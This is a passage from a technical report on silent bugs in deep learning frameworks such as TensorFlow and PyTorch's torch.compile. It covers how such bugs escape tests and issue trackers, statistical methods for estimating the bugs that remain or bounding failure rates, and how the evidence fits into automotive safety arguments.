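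Still, even the direct tests miss many wrong values. When the tool added 1 to a number, the tests caught 54% of the changes in the files under test and 13% in the files they call. Some of the planted changes did not affect the program's behaviour, so no test could have caught them. But Jia and colleagues planted no changes in TensorFlow's C++ code, where they expect the Python tests to miss more.

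### Triggering and noticing a bug

Jia, Zhong and colleagues used the same tool in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?* to find out what a user would see. They took three versions of a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, one each built on Theano, TensorFlow and Keras, and planted 1,832 bugs in the programs and the libraries. Training the classifier with its default settings executed only 15.9% of the lines in Theano, 27.8% in TensorFlow and 26.3% in Keras. A bug in any of the other lines, silent or not, would not have affected this user.

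Even a faulty line that runs may do no harm. In one case, the tool changed "equal to" into "not equal to" in the code that Keras uses to average a metric. Keras then took the wrong branch, but the result was the same because both branches counted the items in the same way. Judging from the code, this works only if the user hasn't given the items different weights. Suppose two items have values of 10 and 2 and weights of 1 and 3. The weighted average should be

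(1 × 10 + 3 × 2) / (1 + 3) = 4

but the faulty code would divide by the number of items, 2, and return 8. Users who never set weights could run this code for years without triggering the bug.

Of the 1,832 planted bugs, 1,101 (60%) let the program finish without an error. The finished models mostly had close to normal accuracy. As a group, the faulty versions did not differ significantly from the clean ones after the researchers removed five impossible results, such as an accuracy of 884,543. One bug halved the batch size from 64 to 32. The visible sign was slower training, about 100 seconds instead of 60, which a user could easily attribute to a busy computer.

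The experiment is good evidence that someone who checks only the final accuracy will miss many faults. Jia and colleagues also cite earlier work in which identical training runs differed in accuracy by around 10%, so a bug that lowers accuracy by two percentage points would not stand out. But the 60% is not an estimate of how many real bugs are silent, because it includes harmless changes and comes from one small application on old versions of the libraries. Comparing group averages can also hide large effects of individual bugs, and 50 of the faulty versions did have unusually low accuracy.

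Many of the planted bugs made no observable difference to the trained model. Real bugs of the same kind would be very hard to detect, so they would be missing from any collection of known bugs. The paper describes this as survival bias in research on real bugs.

### What 103 TensorFlow users had noticed

Tambon and colleagues asked 103 TensorFlow users whether they had ever encountered each of the seven categories of silent bug in the team's Keras study.

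| Category | Had met it | Bugs in the Keras sample |
|---|---|---|
| Performance degradation | 55% | 4 |
| Wrong shape | 51% | 6 |
| Wrong parameter setting | 48% | 16 |
| Wrong save/reload | 47% | 10 |
| Wrong calculation | 45% | 23 |
| Wrong displayed message | 34% | 15 |
| Wrong structure | 28% | 3 |

Respondents could report only the bugs they knew they had met. Someone who had unknowingly trained a model on wrong gradients would have answered "no". One respondent wrote of a wrong parameter setting, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". Another described TensorFlow returning vectors of zeros on a GPU, without a warning, when a program looked up word embeddings with negative indices.

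In the survey, 72.8% of respondents said silent bugs were more problematic than bugs that cause errors or hangs, but the respondents may not be typical. At most 2.5% of the 4,187 people the researchers emailed replied, and the exact share is unclear because the survey was also posted on Reddit. Of the people emailed, 605 had posted or commented on the Keras issues in the study. Users who have struggled with silent bugs also have more reason to answer a survey about them.

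The categories of bug that users meet most often differ from those with the most bugs in the tracker. Performance degradation is at the top of one list and near the bottom of the other. Tambon and colleagues report a Kendall's τ of −0.24 between the two rankings, although the percentages in their table give −0.14. With only seven categories, neither value is strong evidence, since more than half of all random orderings would give a τ at least as far from zero as −0.24. The data show no sign that the tracker reflects how often users meet each type of bug.

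### Blaming the framework and reporting the bug

A user who notices a strange result must also suspect the framework before reporting a bug in it. Tambon and colleagues argue that, without an error message, users may assume the problem is in their own code. Simon made that assumption about the PyTorch bug on her MacBook, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

In the survey, users found many silent bugs hard to diagnose. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), 54% of respondents rated the difficulty of diagnosing wrong calculations as 4 or 5, compared with 56% for wrong parameter settings and only 20% for wrong shapes. Users have little to put in a bug report if they never find the cause, and they may not bother to write one if they find a workaround.

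Developers also fix bugs that nobody has reported. Of the 202 TensorFlow fixes in Jia and colleagues' study of bug records, 118 had no bug report, so a study of issues alone would have missed more than half of them. Issue trackers can miss any kind of bug this way, and they undercount silent bugs relative to crashes only if crashes are more likely to be reported. Yuan and colleagues suggest that they are, to explain why they found 88 crashes but only 28 inconsistencies in TorchDynamo.

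### Reproducing, confirming and fixing it

Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, tried to reproduce 165 bugs and succeeded with 148 (90%). Almost none of the bugs appeared when the researchers ran the posted code unchanged, so they had to supply missing parts, such as input data or the network itself. They also cite an earlier study in which only 3% of deep learning bugs were reproducible. The gap suggests that the success rate depends heavily on how much work people put in, and a developer with hundreds of open reports may put in less than a researcher.

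Most of these bugs were in users' own programs, so the rates may not apply to frameworks. Silent framework bugs are probably harder to reproduce with made-up data. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a function stopped with an error because its input had the wrong format, and random data in the same format produced the same error. A wrong result from acosh, by contrast, appears only if the made-up data include a very large number.

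Even a reported bug may go uncounted if no developer confirms it. *On Reporting Performance and Accuracy Bugs for Deep Learning Frameworks* (Long and Chen, 2022) examined 664 reports of poor speed, memory use or accuracy in ten frameworks from 2014 to 2019. Depending on the framework, between 69% and 100% of the closed reports were unclassified or unrelated to an actual bug. The top of this range may mean little, because three frameworks had only two or three closed reports in the sample.

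Some of these reports were false alarms, such as user mistakes. But others were closed as "not reproducible" or "stale", or for "lack of activity", and none of these reasons shows that the framework was correct. Some projects automatically close reports that nobody has commented on for a while, so a real bug can disappear from the list of open issues and remain in the code.

About half of the reports that did reveal a bug were closed without a patch made directly for them. Many researchers accept a bug only if its report links to a fix, but Tambon and colleagues also accepted evidence that the bug was gone in a later version. Requiring a precise fix in the code would have excluded 48 of their 77 silent bugs (62%). They suspect that developers fixed many of those 48 while working on a bug with more obvious symptoms, in which case a study of fixes would record only the more obvious bug.

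### How 2,542 torch.compile issues became 116 bugs

Li and colleagues published the count at each stage of their selection, so readers can see where real bugs may have dropped out. They started with all closed PyTorch issues containing "torch.compile" from a two-year period.

| What they removed | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requests, requests for help and other non-bugs | 581 | 1,961 |
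| Issues about other parts of PyTorch | 379 | 1,582 |
| Crashes and other symptoms | 1,329 | 253 |
| Issues that developers had not confirmed | 93 | 160 |
| Duplicates | 34 | 126 |
| Issues without a clear cause | 10 | 116 |

Li and colleagues were clearly right to remove the 34 duplicates, since a bug that two people report is still one bug. But the ten issues they removed in the last step were probably real bugs, because developers had confirmed them and they weren't duplicates. They removed these issues because they remained unresolved, had no clear description of the cause, or had no link to a fix.

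The 93 unconfirmed issues are harder to judge. In some, a developer had commented that the behaviour was expected. These will mostly be false alarms, although developers and users can disagree about how much rounding error is acceptable. Developers had closed the others without fixing anything, and these could include real bugs. The paper doesn't give separate numbers for the two groups.

If the ten are genuine, the 253 reports therefore describe at least 126 real bugs, and at most 219 if all of the 93 are also genuine and distinct. The final 116 would be 92% of the real bugs in the first case and 53% in the second. The 581 issues removed in the first step may have included more real bugs, because Li and colleagues treated any issue that no developer had confirmed as a non-bug. They also excluded reports that were still open.

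These rules suited the study's purpose of finding what causes wrong results in torch.compile, because 116 well-understood bugs are more useful for that than 219 doubtful ones. The rules are a problem only if someone takes 116 as the number of wrong-result bugs torch.compile had in those two years.

### Correcting for unequal reporting

If silent bugs are less likely than others to reach the tracker, their share of the reports is too low. The size of the error is easy to calculate if both reporting probabilities are known. Suppose a tracker contains 100 bugs, 20 of them silent. A silent bug has a probability of 0.1 of being reported, and any other bug has a probability of 0.5. The estimated numbers of bugs are then

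silent: 20 / 0.1 = 200

other: 80 / 0.5 = 160

The tracker contains only a tenth of the silent bugs but half of the others. Silent bugs therefore make up only 20% of the reported bugs, although they account for 200 of all 360 bugs, or about 56%.

For the share, only the ratio between the two probabilities matters:

| Other bugs are more likely to be reported by a factor of | True silent share if 20% of reported bugs are silent |
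|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 71% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for a deep learning framework, so 56% is only an illustration. But the ratio can be large without a large difference at any one step. If a silent bug had an 80% chance of passing each of the eight steps and a non-silent bug had a 95% chance, their chances of passing all eight would be 17% and 66%, a ratio of about four.

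The planted bugs offer a rough comparison. If 60% of real bugs were silent, as in the accuracy experiment, and silent bugs were one-sixth as likely to be reported as other bugs, they would make up 20% of the reports. But the planted bugs included harmless changes and had not been through the frameworks' own tests, so this comparison doesn't measure that reporting ratio either. The calculation also gives only a share, and estimating the total number of bugs requires other statistical methods.

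### When the share of silent bugs is too high

Some samples have the opposite bias, such as the high-priority torch.compile issues described earlier. They included 57 wrong results and 81 other problems (a ratio of 0.70), compared with 253 and 1,329 among all closed bug reports (0.19). A wrong-result report was therefore about 3.7 times as likely as another report to get the high-priority label. This estimate assumes that the mix of reports was similar in the two periods, which overlap for only one year.

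The two biases can partly cancel out. If silent bugs were one-fifth as likely to be reported as other bugs, the 16.0% share of wrong results among all torch.compile bug reports would correspond to a true share of about 49%. The 41.3% in the high-priority sample would then coincidentally be closer to that figure than the 16.0% is.

False alarms can also inflate the share of silent bugs. If all 93 unconfirmed reports were mistaken and every other bug report was genuine, the share of wrong results would fall from 16.0% to 10.7% (160/1,489). This is an extreme case, because reports of crashes include false alarms too.

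Researchers' bug reports can also raise the share of wrong results, because a fuzzer can find a bug without a user triggering it or noticing a strange result. Adding AlignGuard's 14 high-priority bugs to the high-priority sample would raise the share from 41.3% to 46.7%. ∇Fuzz had a larger effect in mid-2022, when it accounted for more than half of PyTorch's new high-priority issues on automatic differentiation.

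Not all fuzzers raise the share of silent bugs in a tracker. Only six of OATest's 42 confirmed bugs (14%) were wrong results, so its reports would lower the share in a tracker where 20% of the bugs are silent. Researchers studying what ordinary users report should therefore count fuzzer reports separately, but those estimating how many bugs the code contains should include them, because leaving them out would make the undercount larger.

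## Estimating how many silent bugs remain

A residual bug is one that is still in a released version after all the testing and reporting so far. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the number of residual silent bugs in TensorFlow, PyTorch or any deep learning compiler. Researchers have established methods for estimating this number in other software, and the published data on torch.compile and TensorFlow are good enough to try some of them.

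### The number of bugs and the chance of meeting one

People who rely on a framework usually care more about how likely they are to run into a bug than about how many bugs it has. Suppose framework A has one silent bug that corrupts 1 in 100 predictions, and framework B has 1,000 silent bugs that each corrupt 1 in 10 million. Together, B's bugs corrupt at most 1 in 10,000 predictions, which is a hundredth of A's rate.

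Real bugs also differ greatly in how often they cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A single user could ignore such a fault, but if a million copies of the program ran continuously, one of them would hit it about every two days.

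The probability also depends on the user, since a bug in acosh can't affect a model that never uses it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment, and they point out that the right unit for measuring it varies too. The natural unit is often one prediction for a deployed model, but it may be a whole training run for a bug that corrupts gradients, and few teams can afford thousands of training runs as tests.

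The first two methods below estimate the number of bugs. The rest estimate or bound a probability, which is what a safety argument usually needs.

### Capture-recapture on a benchmark with a known total

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch n₁ fish, mark them and release them, then catch n₂ fish and find that m have marks. If the second catch is a random sample, the marked share of it should be about the same as the marked share of the whole population:

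m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

For software, two testing tools replace the two catches, and m is the number of bugs that both find. The 77 wrong-result bugs that Li and colleagues used to compare fuzzers for torch.compile are a good test of the method because the total is known. NeuRI and WhiteFox each found 12 of them, so the estimated total is 144/m.

The published counts limit m to between one and five. Each of the two fuzzers found seven bugs that no other fuzzer found, so they have at most five in common. Together they found 24 − m different bugs, and each of the other three fuzzers found at least one that no other fuzzer did. The five fuzzers found 26 different bugs in total, so 24 − m + 3 is at most 26, and m is at least one.

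The last column of the table shows how likely each overlap would be if all 77 bugs were equally easy to find and the two fuzzers worked independently.

| Bugs in common | Estimated total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | 11% |
| 1 | 144 | 29% |
| 2 | 72 | 32% |
| 3 | 48 | 19% |
| 4 | 36 | 7% |
| 5 | 29 | 1.5% |

Twelve bugs per tool are too few for a useful estimate. An overlap of two would give almost the right answer, but partly by luck. Even under ideal conditions, overlaps of one and three are also common, and they give estimates that differ by a factor of three.

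The other problem is that some bugs are much easier to find than others, and more data would not fix this. Suppose 20 of the 77 bugs are easy, and each fuzzer has a 50% chance of finding any one of them. The other 57 are hard, and the chance for each is 2 in 57. Each fuzzer then finds about 10 easy bugs and 2 hard ones, which matches the real total of 12. The fuzzers share about 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 easy bugs and almost no hard ones, so the method estimates about 29 bugs in total and misses most of the hard ones.

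In the extreme case, no tool finds a bug, as happened with the 15 graph bugs in the benchmark. The fuzzers' results could not reveal that those bugs exist.

Tools that search different places cause the opposite error. The fuzzers found six memory bugs. WhiteFox found the two involving memory layout, NeuRI found three of the four involving in-place operations, and NNSmith found the fourth. If tools specialise like this, they find few of the same bugs and the estimate is too high. The two errors can also cancel out, so an estimate close to the truth doesn't show that the assumptions hold.

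The method is even harder to apply to the bugs that remain in torch.compile, because someone has to decide when two tools have found the same bug. For this reason, Li and colleagues did not count wrong results outside their benchmark.

### Planting bugs

Fault seeding replaces one of the two tools with bugs that the researchers plant themselves. If the tests catch s of S planted bugs and also find r real ones, and if real bugs are as easy to catch as planted ones, the total number of real bugs is about

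N ≈ r × S / s

Jia and colleagues planted bugs in TensorFlow to measure the quality of its unit tests, not to estimate a total, but their detection rates show how sensitive the formula is. Suppose the tests find 30 real bugs in a new version before its release:

| Planted change | Caught | Estimated real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping arithmetic operators, such as plus and minus | 19 of 20 | 32 |
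| All changes | 346 of 525 | 46 |
| Swapping True and False | 9 of 22 | 73 |
| Removing a decorator, a line that wraps a function | 5 of 73 | 438 |

The estimate depends on which kind of planted bug is most like real silent bugs, and nobody knows which kind is. Jia and colleagues found that the tests caught wrong logic more often than wrong values. In one case, they changed a setting's default from True to False, and the tests still passed because they always set it explicitly. A user who relied on the default would have got different behaviour without an error.

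Leaving out the planted bugs that caused crashes or hangs would bring the comparison closer to silent bugs. Assertions caught 111 of the remaining 290 planted bugs, or 38%. If the tests had found 30 real wrong-result bugs, the estimated total would be about 78, leaving 48 unfound. This is still only a guess about TensorFlow, because bugs in its C++ code, or in Python code that no test reaches, are probably harder to catch than the planted ones.

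The formula also fails on a finished release if it uses the release's own tests. Developers normally fix whatever those tests find, so r is zero, which makes the estimate zero. Estimating the remaining bugs requires either a count from before the fixes or a new set of tests.

### Good-Turing estimates from fuzzing

A fuzzer that keeps finding the same bugs has probably found most of what it can find. The Good-Turing estimate turns this idea into a number. It divides the number of things seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 1,000 random models expose 12 bugs in a compiler, and three of those bugs appeared in only one model each, the chance that the next model exposes a new bug is about

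3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

The 0.3% is a probability, so it doesn't determine how many bugs remain. It could come from one undiscovered bug that affects 1 in 333 models or from 1,000 bugs that each affect about 1 in 333,000.

Fuzzers usually find few bugs, so *STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to paths, the routes that inputs take through a program's code. In its example, the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million after twelve hours of fuzzing and 0.8 in a million after a day. The paper treats this figure as an upper limit on the chance that the next input would reveal a vulnerability, because an input that follows a new path may be harmless.

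That limit doesn't hold for silent bugs. A program that evaluates the textbook formula for acosh may take the same path for an input of 2, where it returns the right result, and for 10²⁰, where it wrongly returns infinity. The fuzzer could therefore cover every path and still miss a wrong result on one of them. Counting wrong results instead of paths avoids this problem, but then the estimate covers only errors that the fuzzer's oracle detects.

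The estimate also describes the fuzzer's inputs rather than a user's. That is appropriate for some security questions. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that an assessor could use such an estimate to judge the chance that an attacker with a similar fuzzer and no more resources will find a vulnerability the assessor missed. But most torch.compile users don't feed it random models. Their programs contain the ordinary Python features that trigger the graph bugs, and fuzzers rarely generate those features.

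The benchmark allows a rough check. The five fuzzers found 26 of its 77 bugs, with 38 detections in total, and between 17 and 21 of those bugs were found by only one fuzzer. If the detections were random draws, the next one would have a 45% to 55% chance of being a new bug. They weren't random, since a fuzzer counts each bug only once, but the high figure was at least consistent with the many bugs that remained, as the fuzzers had missed 51.

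### What a run of passing tests can prove

It is possible to limit the probability of failure without finding any bugs. Suppose each use of a tool has the same probability p of giving a wrong result, independently of the others. The probability that n tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 1 in 10,000 or more, the probability that 29,956 tests would all pass would be less than 5%. So if all 29,956 pass, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000. For small p, the number of tests needed is close to 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3.

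| Failure probability to rule out | Passing tests for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

A plan that allows one failure needs more tests, about 47,400 to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because it is tempting to extend the testing whenever a failure turns up.

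Running this many tests is easier for deep learning than for many other safety-critical systems. At a tenth of a second per prediction, 30,000 tests take 50 minutes and don't require a million-dollar cluster. Meeting the assumptions is harder than running the tests.

#### Tests that don't match real use

The tests must be a random sample of the inputs, models and settings the tool will handle in use. Suppose 1% of real batches are large enough to overflow a 32-bit index and give a wrong result, but every test uses a small batch. All 30,000 tests will pass, and running more small-batch tests would not reveal the failures.

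If a tester knows that a share u of real use lies outside the tested range, the honest limit is roughly

u + (1 − u) × (limit from the tests)

because every use outside the range might fail. With u = 0.1% and a tested limit of 0.01%, the total is about 0.11%, eleven times the tested limit. Beyond this point, more tests of the familiar cases hardly help.

The independence of the tests matters as much as their coverage. If a tester compiles 300 models and runs 100 inputs through each, there are 30,000 results. But a compiler bug often depends on the model's structure, so all 100 runs of one model may pass or fail together. In the worst case there are only 300 independent tests. If they all pass, the tester can rule out a failure probability above 1% with 95% confidence, whereas 30,000 independent passes would lower that limit to 0.01%. The tests also need to use the software version, GPU and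 settings that the user will deploy.

#### Errors that the oracle misses

A passing test is useful only if a wrong result would have made it fail. Suppose each test has a probability p of producing a wrong result, and the oracle detects 10% of wrong results. The chance of a recorded failure is then p/10 per test, so 30,000 passing tests limit p to at most 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The tester would need 300,000 passing tests to restore the limit of 1 in 10,000.

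Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every wrong result has some chance of being detected. The FlagGems bug that made a variance too large by 0.00002 stayed below the usual tolerance, so repeating the same kind of test would never have exposed it. The demonstration that accompanies *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reproduces three classes of real kernel bug that pass the standard single-input check but fail a comparison with a float64 reference over varied inputs.

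A stricter oracle makes testing slower. Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that judging each answer often makes a test take longer than running the program itself. For a language model, the float64 reference may be many times slower than the deployed version.

### The limits for very low failure rates

Some systems need much lower failure rates than 1 in 10,000. Civil aircraft, for example, are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Widely used AI services have the same problem, since a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100,000 wrong predictions in a billion.

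Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such reliability by testing. For a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take around 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Developers also fix bugs as they test, and reliability growth models account for this by using the times between past failures to predict how reliable the program is after the latest fix. However, testing finds the frequent bugs first, so each later fix tends to improve reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a command and control system had run for 6,380 units of time when its 40th failure occurred, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054.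 The total testing time had grown from 22 to 70 times the estimated mean time to the next failure.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for a small experimental program. Its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 as developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second.

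Part of this argument may not apply to deep learning systems. Butler and Finelli themselves show that testing becomes feasible if a system receives inputs rarely and a test runs much faster than real time. A model that makes one important decision a day could be tested on years of decisions in seconds. Three billion tests at a tenth of a second each would take 9.5 years on one machine but three and a half days on 1,000. But testers would still need three billion representative inputs and a reliable way to judge the outputs, and for most models neither exists.

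Researchers draw different practical conclusions from these limits. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, accepts that measurement won't always be practical but argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible, because the value of a modest result depends on the application. For example, a demonstrated failure limit of 1 in 10,000 is useful if the application needs 1 in 1,000 but of little help if it needs 1 in a billion.

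### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides test results, an assessor may have other evidence about a tool, such as simple code, expert review, or the good record of similar versions. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible value of p, and the test results then shift probability towards the values that fit them.

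The result depends heavily on the prior. A common prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, after n passing tests, the probability that the next n uses all succeed is only about 50%. A more favourable prior could give 99% from the same tests, and few people can defend an exact prior for a deep learning compiler.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, and the method gives the most pessimistic result across all priors that fit those beliefs (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure.

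A simple version is possible to work out by hand. Suppose the assessor's only belief is that, with probability θ, no bug in the tool can affect this particular use. If the tool does have a relevant bug, p could be anything. After n passing tests, the probability that the next n uses also succeed is

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)²ⁿ) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

The worst p is an intermediate value, because a large p would have made the tests fail and a tiny one would hardly matter in the next n uses. With θ = 50% and n = 30,000, the worst p is about 1 in 34,000, and the formula gives 83%.

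| Initial belief that no bug affects this use | Guaranteed probability before testing | After n passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% |

These values are for the next n uses, whatever n is. The guaranteed probability is higher for fewer uses. With θ = 50% and 30,000 passing tests, the next 3,000 uses all succeed with a probability of at least 97%. For the next billion uses, the guaranteed probability drops to about 50%, because 30,000 tests can't rule out a bug that affects one use in ten million.

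This only partly overcomes the classic limits, because much of the confidence comes from θ. The bug records make it hard to believe that PyTorch as a whole has no silent bugs. A 50% belief that there are none could be reasonable for one fixed model on one version of PyTorch and one type of GPU, especially if the team has checked each operator separately. But the assessor has to argue for that number without using the passing tests, which have already been counted once.

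*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) both develop versions of the method for tests that may be correlated, as in the example with 300 models. These versions still need a sound oracle and tests that represent real use.

### Whether the evidence survives a new release

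Strictly, 30,000 passing tests apply only to the software that passed them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the changed program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. A team that upgrades PyTorch every few months would have to restart the count each time, and a new driver or cuDNN version can also restart it.

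An assessor who has good reason to think that the new release is at least as reliable as the old one can keep some of the evidence. This is known as an improvement argument in research on conservative Bayesian inference. For example, if the assessor is 95% sure that p was below 1 in 10,000 in the old release and 95% sure that the new release is no worse, they can be at least 90% sure that p is still below 1 in 10,000. But the new release has to be no worse for this particular use. A release with fewer bugs overall may still contain a new one in the only attention kernel that the model uses.

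Rerunning the tests is often better. The team can save the 30,000 inputs with the outputs it judged correct and use them for a cross-version test, so nobody has to work out the right answers again. If all the outputs match within a justified tolerance, the rerun supports a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the new release.

The saved inputs lose their value if people adjust the software to pass them. Suppose a team tries ten combinations of compiler settings and keeps the first one that passes everything. If all ten failed on exactly 1 in 10,000 inputs on average, each would have about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 40% with separate random samples. The team should choose the settings first and then test them on new inputs. It also needs to replace old inputs when real use changes, for instance when users start sending much longer texts.

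## Using the evidence in a safety argument

Test results help a safety argument only if they support a specific claim. For machine learning tools, that claim is usually that no undetected tool error makes the deployed model unsafe. The claim is false only if a tool has a bug that affects this model, every check misses the effect, and the effect breaches a safety requirement. A team can therefore defend the claim even though bug records show that PyTorch has silent bugs. For each plausible bug, the team needs to show that it can't affect this model, that a check would catch it, or that its effect would be harmless.

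### Tool errors in standards and guidance

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, follows similar reasoning. An assessor considers whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and how likely other steps are to catch that error. These two judgments determine the tool confidence level (TCL), from 1 to 3. A tool at TCL1 needs no further qualification, but at TCL2 or TCL3 the team has to justify relying on it.

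Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, apply this to an illustrative lane-keeping system. They warn that other steps are unlikely to catch errors in machine learning tools, so several tools could be at tool confidence level (TCL) 2 or 3. But they rate PyTorch and TensorFlow TCL1 in their example because the team uses both, the two have different internal architectures, and the final models are tested extensively.

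Treating the two frameworks as independent seems too generous, because on Nvidia GPUs both can pass a convolution to cuDNN, where a bug can affect both. Radlak and colleagues likewise judge two lane-detection models insufficiently diverse because both come from the same framework, which may have a fault in a layer that both models use.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and software tools, according to slides by the safety consultancy exida (2025). A vendor's web page, Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, says that the tool-confidence principles of ISO 26262 apply there too. However, ISO notes that the specification gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods, which would seem to include a language model that writes GPU kernels.

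Worked examples tend not to cover tool errors. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) asks developers to justify their tool chain, including the choice of TensorFlow or PyTorch. It also asks for evidence that the test platform represents the platform the model will run on, but does not develop that part of the argument. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an argument for a traffic-sign detector and assumes that another part of the safety case deals with systematic faults in the execution platform. A team that copied either example would still have to write its own argument about compiler bugs.

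### Three common supports

A safety argument can first draw on a tool's good record in use. In another example, Radlak and colleagues accept a tool partly because it runs on thousands of machines. But a successful run is evidence against a silent bug only if it used the code where the bug would be and somebody would have noticed a wrong result. For example, more successful runs on Nvidia GPUs would not have revealed the Apple GPU bug that froze half of Simon's network.

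The second support is validation, which means testing the tool on cases with known answers. Radlak and colleagues' example includes unit tests and an independently developed validation suite, which are better evidence than the tool's popularity. But a suite that called each compiled model only once would have missed the stale-graph bug in torch.compile.

A team can also check the tool's output, which doesn't require knowing what is wrong inside the tool. The check has to be sensitive to a bug's effects. Anthropic's evaluations missed the dropped-token bug. Comparing individual token choices with those of a correct implementation would have been more sensitive to it than scoring the final answers.

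### Why a bug's place in the process matters

A bug that affects only training can harm the finished model only through its weights, and those are the same weights the team tests. If wrong gradients make a pedestrian detector worse at recognising children, a test with enough images of children will reveal the weakness even if nobody finds the cause. The detector's performance in conditions missing from the test remains uncertain, as it would for a correctly trained model.

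There is an exception if the bug also affects the forward computation. Suppose an operator returns 2 when it should return 4, and the correct final output is 12. Training can compensate by setting the next step's weight to 6, since 2 × 6 = 12, and the model passes its tests in the same framework. A compiler that implements the operator correctly will then break the model, because the deployed version computes 4 × 6 = 24.

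Compiler bugs are more dangerous when testing is done before compilation, because the program tested is then not the one that runs in the vehicle. If a detector reports a pedestrian at a confidence of 0.448 or more, and compilation lowers a score from 0.450 to 0.445, the compiled detector misses a pedestrian that the original detector reported in testing.

A bug in the evaluation code corrupts the evidence about a model without changing the model itself. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) inadvertently shows how easily wrong figures can go unnoticed in a published safety case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system, tested in a simulator, whose pedestrian detector is a PyTorch model with about 7.5 million parameters. For pedestrians within 50 metres, one table lists 2,972 misses and a detection rate of 98.05% with an extra safety check switched on. Both figures fit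 the counts for 80 metres instead.

The correct figures follow from the paper's other counts. The detector missed 165 pedestrians without the safety check, and the check removed another 86,847 − 84,085 = 2,762 correct detections. That makes 2,927 misses, and the detection rate is

84,085 / (84,085 + 2,927) ≈ 96.6%

The miss rate was therefore 3.4%, not 2.0%. The error was probably a copying mistake, not a software bug. It did no harm, because the paper uses the correct count elsewhere to show that the model met its requirement. But retraining the model or adding test images would not have exposed the error.

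Evaluation code can also hide a weakness by skipping images. Without the safety check, SMIRK's detector missed 165 of 1,031 pedestrians who were partly out of view. If a bug left out all 1,031 images, the overall detection rate would rise only from 97.90% to 97.97%. A team can guard against this by deleting, say, 100 correct detections from a saved set of results and checking that the code reports exactly 100 more misses. Repeating this test for each important group of images also helps.

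A separate company led SMIRK's verification, which protects well against developers tuning a model to its test but not against a bug in an evaluation library that both teams use.

### A pedestrian detector compiled for a vehicle

Suppose a team trains a detector like SMIRK's in PyTorch, tests it there, exports it to ONNX, and compiles it with TensorRT for the Nvidia chip in a car. The camera supplies one image of 752 × 480 pixels at a time. Silent bugs raise at least five doubts about the result:

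| Doubt | Evidence that answers it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation may have changed the tested model | Tests of the final compiled model on the car's hardware | Situations missing from the tests |
| Accuracy scores may hide small numerical errors | Comparison with an independent implementation | Errors that both share |
| The model may use a rarely tested part of the software | A short list of permitted operators and fixed tensor shapes | Bugs in the permitted operators |
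| A later update may change the results | Fixed versions and a saved copy of the compiled model | Bugs already in those versions |
| An error may appear only on the road | Checks at run time | Wrong outputs that look plausible |

**Testing the compiled model** is the most direct safeguard. AMLAS recommends running integration tests on the target system, or with the real hardware connected to a simulation, wherever possible. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to assess the differences between the development environment and the target, and to test the AI components separately and as part of the integrated system.

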